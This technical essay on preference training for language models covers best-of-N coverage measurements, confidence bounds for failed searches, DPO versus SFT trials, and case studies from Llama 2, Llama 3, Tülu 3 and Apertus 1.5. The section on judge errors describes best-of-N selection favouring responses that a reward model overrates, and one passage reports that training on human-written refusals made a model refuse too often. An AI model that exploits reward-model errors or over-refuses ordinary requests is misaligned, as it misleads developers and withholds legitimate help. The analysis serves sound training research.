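When a checker exists, a developer can measure coverage directly by counting correct samples. For most prompts, the developer has only a judge or a reward model, and nobody knows how good the best possible response is. A few measurements on the starting model can still show whether the data are likely to cover the optimum, and the developer can reuse the same samples in a small trial of the contrastive and supervised losses.

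### The best score among N samples

The simplest measurement is to draw many responses to each prompt, score them, and plot the average best score against the number of responses, N. *Llama 2* (2023) plots such curves for up to 100 samples and interprets the gap between the highest and median scores as the potential gain from best-of-N fine-tuning.

One batch of n samples per prompt is enough for the whole curve. Sort the scores from lowest to highest as s₁ to s_n. Of the C(n, N) ways to pick N samples, C(i − 1, N − 1) have s_i as their highest score, so the estimated best score is

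Σ s_i · C(i − 1, N − 1)/C(n, N),

with i running from N to n. For the four-response example, the true curves are as follows.

| N | Best score, covered case | Best score, tail case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| 512 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

In the tail case, a developer who stopped at eight samples would see an almost flat curve, as would one whose model already answered every prompt as well as possible. Scoring the dataset's preferred responses on the same scale helps to distinguish the two cases. If those responses score far above the curve, better responses exist but the model rarely writes them.

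The spread of scores within each prompt matters more than how many samples meet a minimum standard. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a recommendation model trained on the best of five reasoning traces. Datasets whose scores varied less within a prompt tended to gain less from this selection. Requiring only that a trace be useful had little effect, because at least one of the five met that requirement for about 97% of training examples.

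Sampling settings also change the curve. With 10 to 100 samples, Llama 2's chat model gave its best results at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3, which makes unlikely words more common. Settings that cut off unlikely words entirely can prevent a rare optimum from being sampled, so a coverage test should leave them off.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose that none of 64 samples for a prompt is as good as the preferred response. If the true success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^64. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

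p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 0.046.

At 95% confidence, the failed search is therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 4.6%. At that rate, 31% of best-of-8 draws would contain a success, which is plenty for best-of-N fine-tuning. In the tail case, where D has a probability of 1%, 53% of 64-sample searches miss it. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 299 samples without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

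Pooling samples from many prompts gives a tighter upper limit on the average success rate. If all 64 samples fail on each of 1,000 prompts, that average is below about 0.005% at the same confidence, and fine-tuning would have almost no successful samples to select from.

### Comparing the model with the preferred responses

The next measurement is the average log-probability per token of the preferred responses under π_ref, compared with the same average for the model's own samples. Whole-response probabilities exaggerate small differences. If preferred responses of 300 tokens average 0.1 less per token, each is about e³⁰, or ten trillion, times less likely than a typical sample of the same length. But the model may still write equally good answers with different wording.

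A low likelihood is nevertheless a useful warning. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of preferred responses for safety training with DPO. Refusals written by people had high perplexity under the fine-tuned model, meaning that the model assigned them low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on refusals that the model itself wrote, after a system prompt told it to refuse, had neither effect.

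If the likelihood is low mainly because of format, a round of SFT on the preferred responses may be enough to prepare the model for DPO. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports more stable training when SFT precedes DPO on pairs collected for a different model family. The suggested reason is that without SFT, the model has to resolve format differences before it can learn from the preferences.

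A judge should also compare the model's best samples with the preferred responses, because likelihood does not measure quality. Sun and colleagues' rule compares the model's ordinary responses with the dataset's, but the best samples matter here because best-of-N fine-tuning trains only on them. If the best of eight samples usually beats the preferred response, the dataset contains little that the model could not generate itself. If it usually loses, the preferred responses are worth keeping. The results should be broken down by type of prompt, since a model can be in the covered case for casual questions and in the tail case for legal ones.

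### A small trial of both losses

None of these measurements shows how well either loss will generalize, so it makes sense to train with both on the same samples and track the reward, the KL divergence from π_ref, and the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses on held-out prompts.

If SFT raises the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses but not the reward, the model is probably learning what the dataset looks like. If DPO lowers both likelihoods while the reward rises, probability has moved to better responses. If the reward falls as well, that suggests harmful displacement, and an SFT term or more distinct pairs may help. Comparing rewards at the same KL divergence from the starting model shows whether one method scores higher only because it has moved the model further.

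Both methods need a fair search over settings. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its Tülu 3 models, an early model averaged 55.7 before preference training on UltraFeedback. Standard DPO lowered this to 55.2. A version of DPO that divides each log-probability ratio by response length scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on its settings. Cutting three passes over the data to one, with the other settings fixed, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. If only one setting had been tried, preference training could therefore have looked either better or worse than leaving the model alone.

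The trial should save money by using fewer prompts, not a smaller model. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied the best online DPO settings for their 8B model to a 70B model. Average response length fell from 280 tokens to 160, and the average coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. The overall average still rose by 1.3 points because scores for chat, safety and several other skills improved, so a single overall reward would have hidden the loss in coding.

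### When the judge is wrong

Errors in the judge can make coverage look better than it is. If a judge accepts 1% of bad responses, it will accept at least one of 64 samples 47% of the time, even if the model never writes a good response.

A larger N makes this worse, because the highest-scoring sample is more likely to be one the judge has badly overrated. In the covered case, suppose the judge scores A, B and C correctly but gives D, a bad response, a score of 3. The judge scores 99% of samples correctly, but best-of-N still picks D whenever D appears.

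| N | Average score from the judge | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1.97 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 2.47 | 1.05 |
| 512 | 2.99 | 0.01 |

The judge's curve keeps rising, as it would if the responses kept improving, but the true reward peaks at about N = 10 and then falls almost to zero.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this effect in general. They let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on samples from π_ref, and C the average coverage coefficient of a good comparison policy. Once N is large enough relative to C, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most about

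R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N · ε²),

leaving out constants, where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second rises, because a larger sample also contains more of the rare responses that the reward model may have misjudged. The best N is roughly proportional to (R_max · C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm. A developer rarely knows C or ε, so nobody can compute this N in advance. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow in proportion to √N, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof.

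They tested best-of-8,192 sampling with Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the model without selection.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

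The samples and the starting model were the same in each column, so whether selection helped on GSM8K depended only on the reward model. The MMLU results have wide margins of error, and the loss there may be due to chance. Larger reward models were not reliably better, since the 3B model did much better than the 7B one on MATH. These experiments selected answers without training on them, but best-of-N fine-tuning would train the model to imitate the same selected answers.

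Huang and colleagues propose replacing the plain maximum with a sampling rule based on the chi-squared penalty from χPO. Its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. With the OASST reward model, the rule produced a 0.9% gain on GSM8K instead of the 5.6% loss, but with better reward models it mostly performed about as well as best-of-N. Their theory predicts this similarity when answers are simply right or wrong, because the average and largest coverage ratios are then equal and a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

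A judge's scores can also be too close to the maximum to show whether responses better than the best samples exist. Xu and colleagues had a 235B Qwen model score responses from 24 models on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the responses they chose as preferred, 86.5% scored at least 4.9. A best-of-N curve near that ceiling would flatten whether or not better responses existed. The judge had also generated 21.6% of the preferred responses, and Xu and colleagues could not rule out a bias towards its own responses.

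A developer can check for such errors by rescoring the selected responses with an independent judge, or by having people read a sample. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested two cheaper checks on models that choose the best of several images. On the 40% of prompts where a judge picked the same image when the images were shown in three different orders, its choices beat random ones by 0.141 rating points. On the other prompts, they were slightly worse than random. Choices that a second, weaker judge agreed with were also worse than random. Both judges may have favoured images near the start of the list.

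### Choosing by case

The measurements suggest which case in the table below is closest. Entries marked (E) are based on experiments, and those marked (I) on inference.

| Where the optimum is | Method favoured | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely under the model and in the data | Best-of-N fine-tuning with a small N (E) | N samples per prompt, and less varied answers (E) | One sample from the trained model scores well below the old best-of-N (I) |
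| Unlikely under the model but in the data | Contrastive training on the pairs, then on fresh samples (E) | A careful search over settings (E) | Held-out reward and the likelihood of preferred responses both fall (E) |
| In neither | New data first, from people, a teacher or easier tasks (I) | Somebody must be able to write good answers (I) | The best-of-N curve stays flat after a round of training (I) |
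| Supplied by a stronger model | SFT on its responses, then DPO if that still helps (E) | Paying for the responses, and copying the teacher's faults (I) | SFT lowers the student's scores (E) |

The evidence for the first row is weaker than its label suggests. It comes mainly from Tajwar and colleagues' tie in Mode Length and from mathematics, where RAFT++ came close to GRPO. The argument for best-of-N in that row is that it is simpler and almost as good.

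The evidence for the second row is stronger, but there are exceptions. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the best of five responses did about as well as DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so a developer with excellent preferred responses should try SFT too. For code infilling, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* recommends SFT on carefully selected examples as the safer default.

For the third row, DPO can sometimes extrapolate to an optimum that appears nowhere in the data, but the clearest cases are artificial tasks with a simple reward, so relying on this extrapolation in a training plan would be unwise.

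The fourth row depends on what the student has already learned. SFT on a strong teacher's responses worked well for Sharma and colleagues' pre-trained models, but made *Olmo 3*'s heavily trained model worse. If SFT fails, DPO can use the same responses as the chosen answers and a weaker model's responses as the rejected ones. Taking the rejected answers from a strong model is riskier. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) took them from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in an exploratory test, and DPO did worse than SFT. The paper suggests that penalising these outputs too strongly steered the model away from what it should have learned.

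The table leaves out the case where the model often writes good responses that the dataset lacks. The developer can then keep the prompts, discard the responses and sample new ones.

### What developers do

Developers of large open models mostly use both methods in sequence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training for Meta's Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. In each round, the developers sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and used a reward model to pick one. They ran SFT on the selected responses and other data, then DPO with a small SFT term. The DPO pairs came mostly from the latest batch of human comparisons between recent models' responses, so those responses were fairly close to what the current model would write.

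Two of Llama 3's coding results fit the coverage account. The 8B and 70B models improved when they trained on a larger model's answers, but the 405B model did not benefit from its own answers until the developers added feedback from running the code. Keeping only answers that a judge scored as perfect improved the average answer, but it initially lowered benchmark results because it removed too many difficult prompts and so narrowed the coverage of prompts. The developers fixed this by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

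Tülu 3 used SFT followed by length-normalised DPO. Adding the model's own responses to the preference data improved the average result. The developers also tried best-of-N fine-tuning, which brought minimal gains, and online DPO, which helped little. Their final data mixture beat UltraFeedback by 3.3 points for the 70B model and 1.8 for the 8B model. They suggest that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than their 70B model, which would mean that UltraFeedback covered good responses less well for the 70B model than for the 8B model.

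*Apertus 1.5*, from October 2026, has more detailed ablations. Online DPO pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of 8 or 12 responses from the current model, while offline DPO takes its pairs from the pool of 24 other models. The 8B runs below started from an SFT model, and the 70B runs started from a model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | 8B, development average | 8B, held-out average | 70B average | 70B response length (tokens) |
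|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 | 54.0 | 253 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 501 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 231 |
| Both in every step | 55.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 | 242 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | – | – |

When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on their final 8B SFT models, online DPO matched the mixture, so they used only online DPO. For the 70B model, they ran offline DPO first because reinforcement learning had shortened the model's answers, and online DPO could choose only among those short answers. The offline pairs supplied longer answers and raised the chat score from 19.5 to 39.5, compared with 24.2 for online DPO. This looks like the case in the second row of the table, although part of the gain may arise because judges often favour longer answers. Offline DPO left 10.6% of outputs degenerate, the same share as before training, while online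 DPO cut this to 2.2%.

In an early set of 8B runs, a programming error made the starting model write all the "online" samples. The best run that used only online DPO still gained 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO. Much of online DPO's benefit may therefore come from training on the model's own text, even if an earlier version of the model wrote it, though the two methods also used different losses and settings.

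These comparisons are all between versions of DPO, so they cannot show whether SFT on the same preferred responses would have done as well. Smaller projects have come closer to testing SFT combined with DPO. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, best-of-N-style SFT before DPO clearly helped the 8B model, but the 27B model's 0.8-point gain might not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Sequent-Prover* reports that, averaged over the datasets, its 4B, 9B and 27B models had higher average accuracy and more consistent results across repeated attempts after DPO than after SFT.
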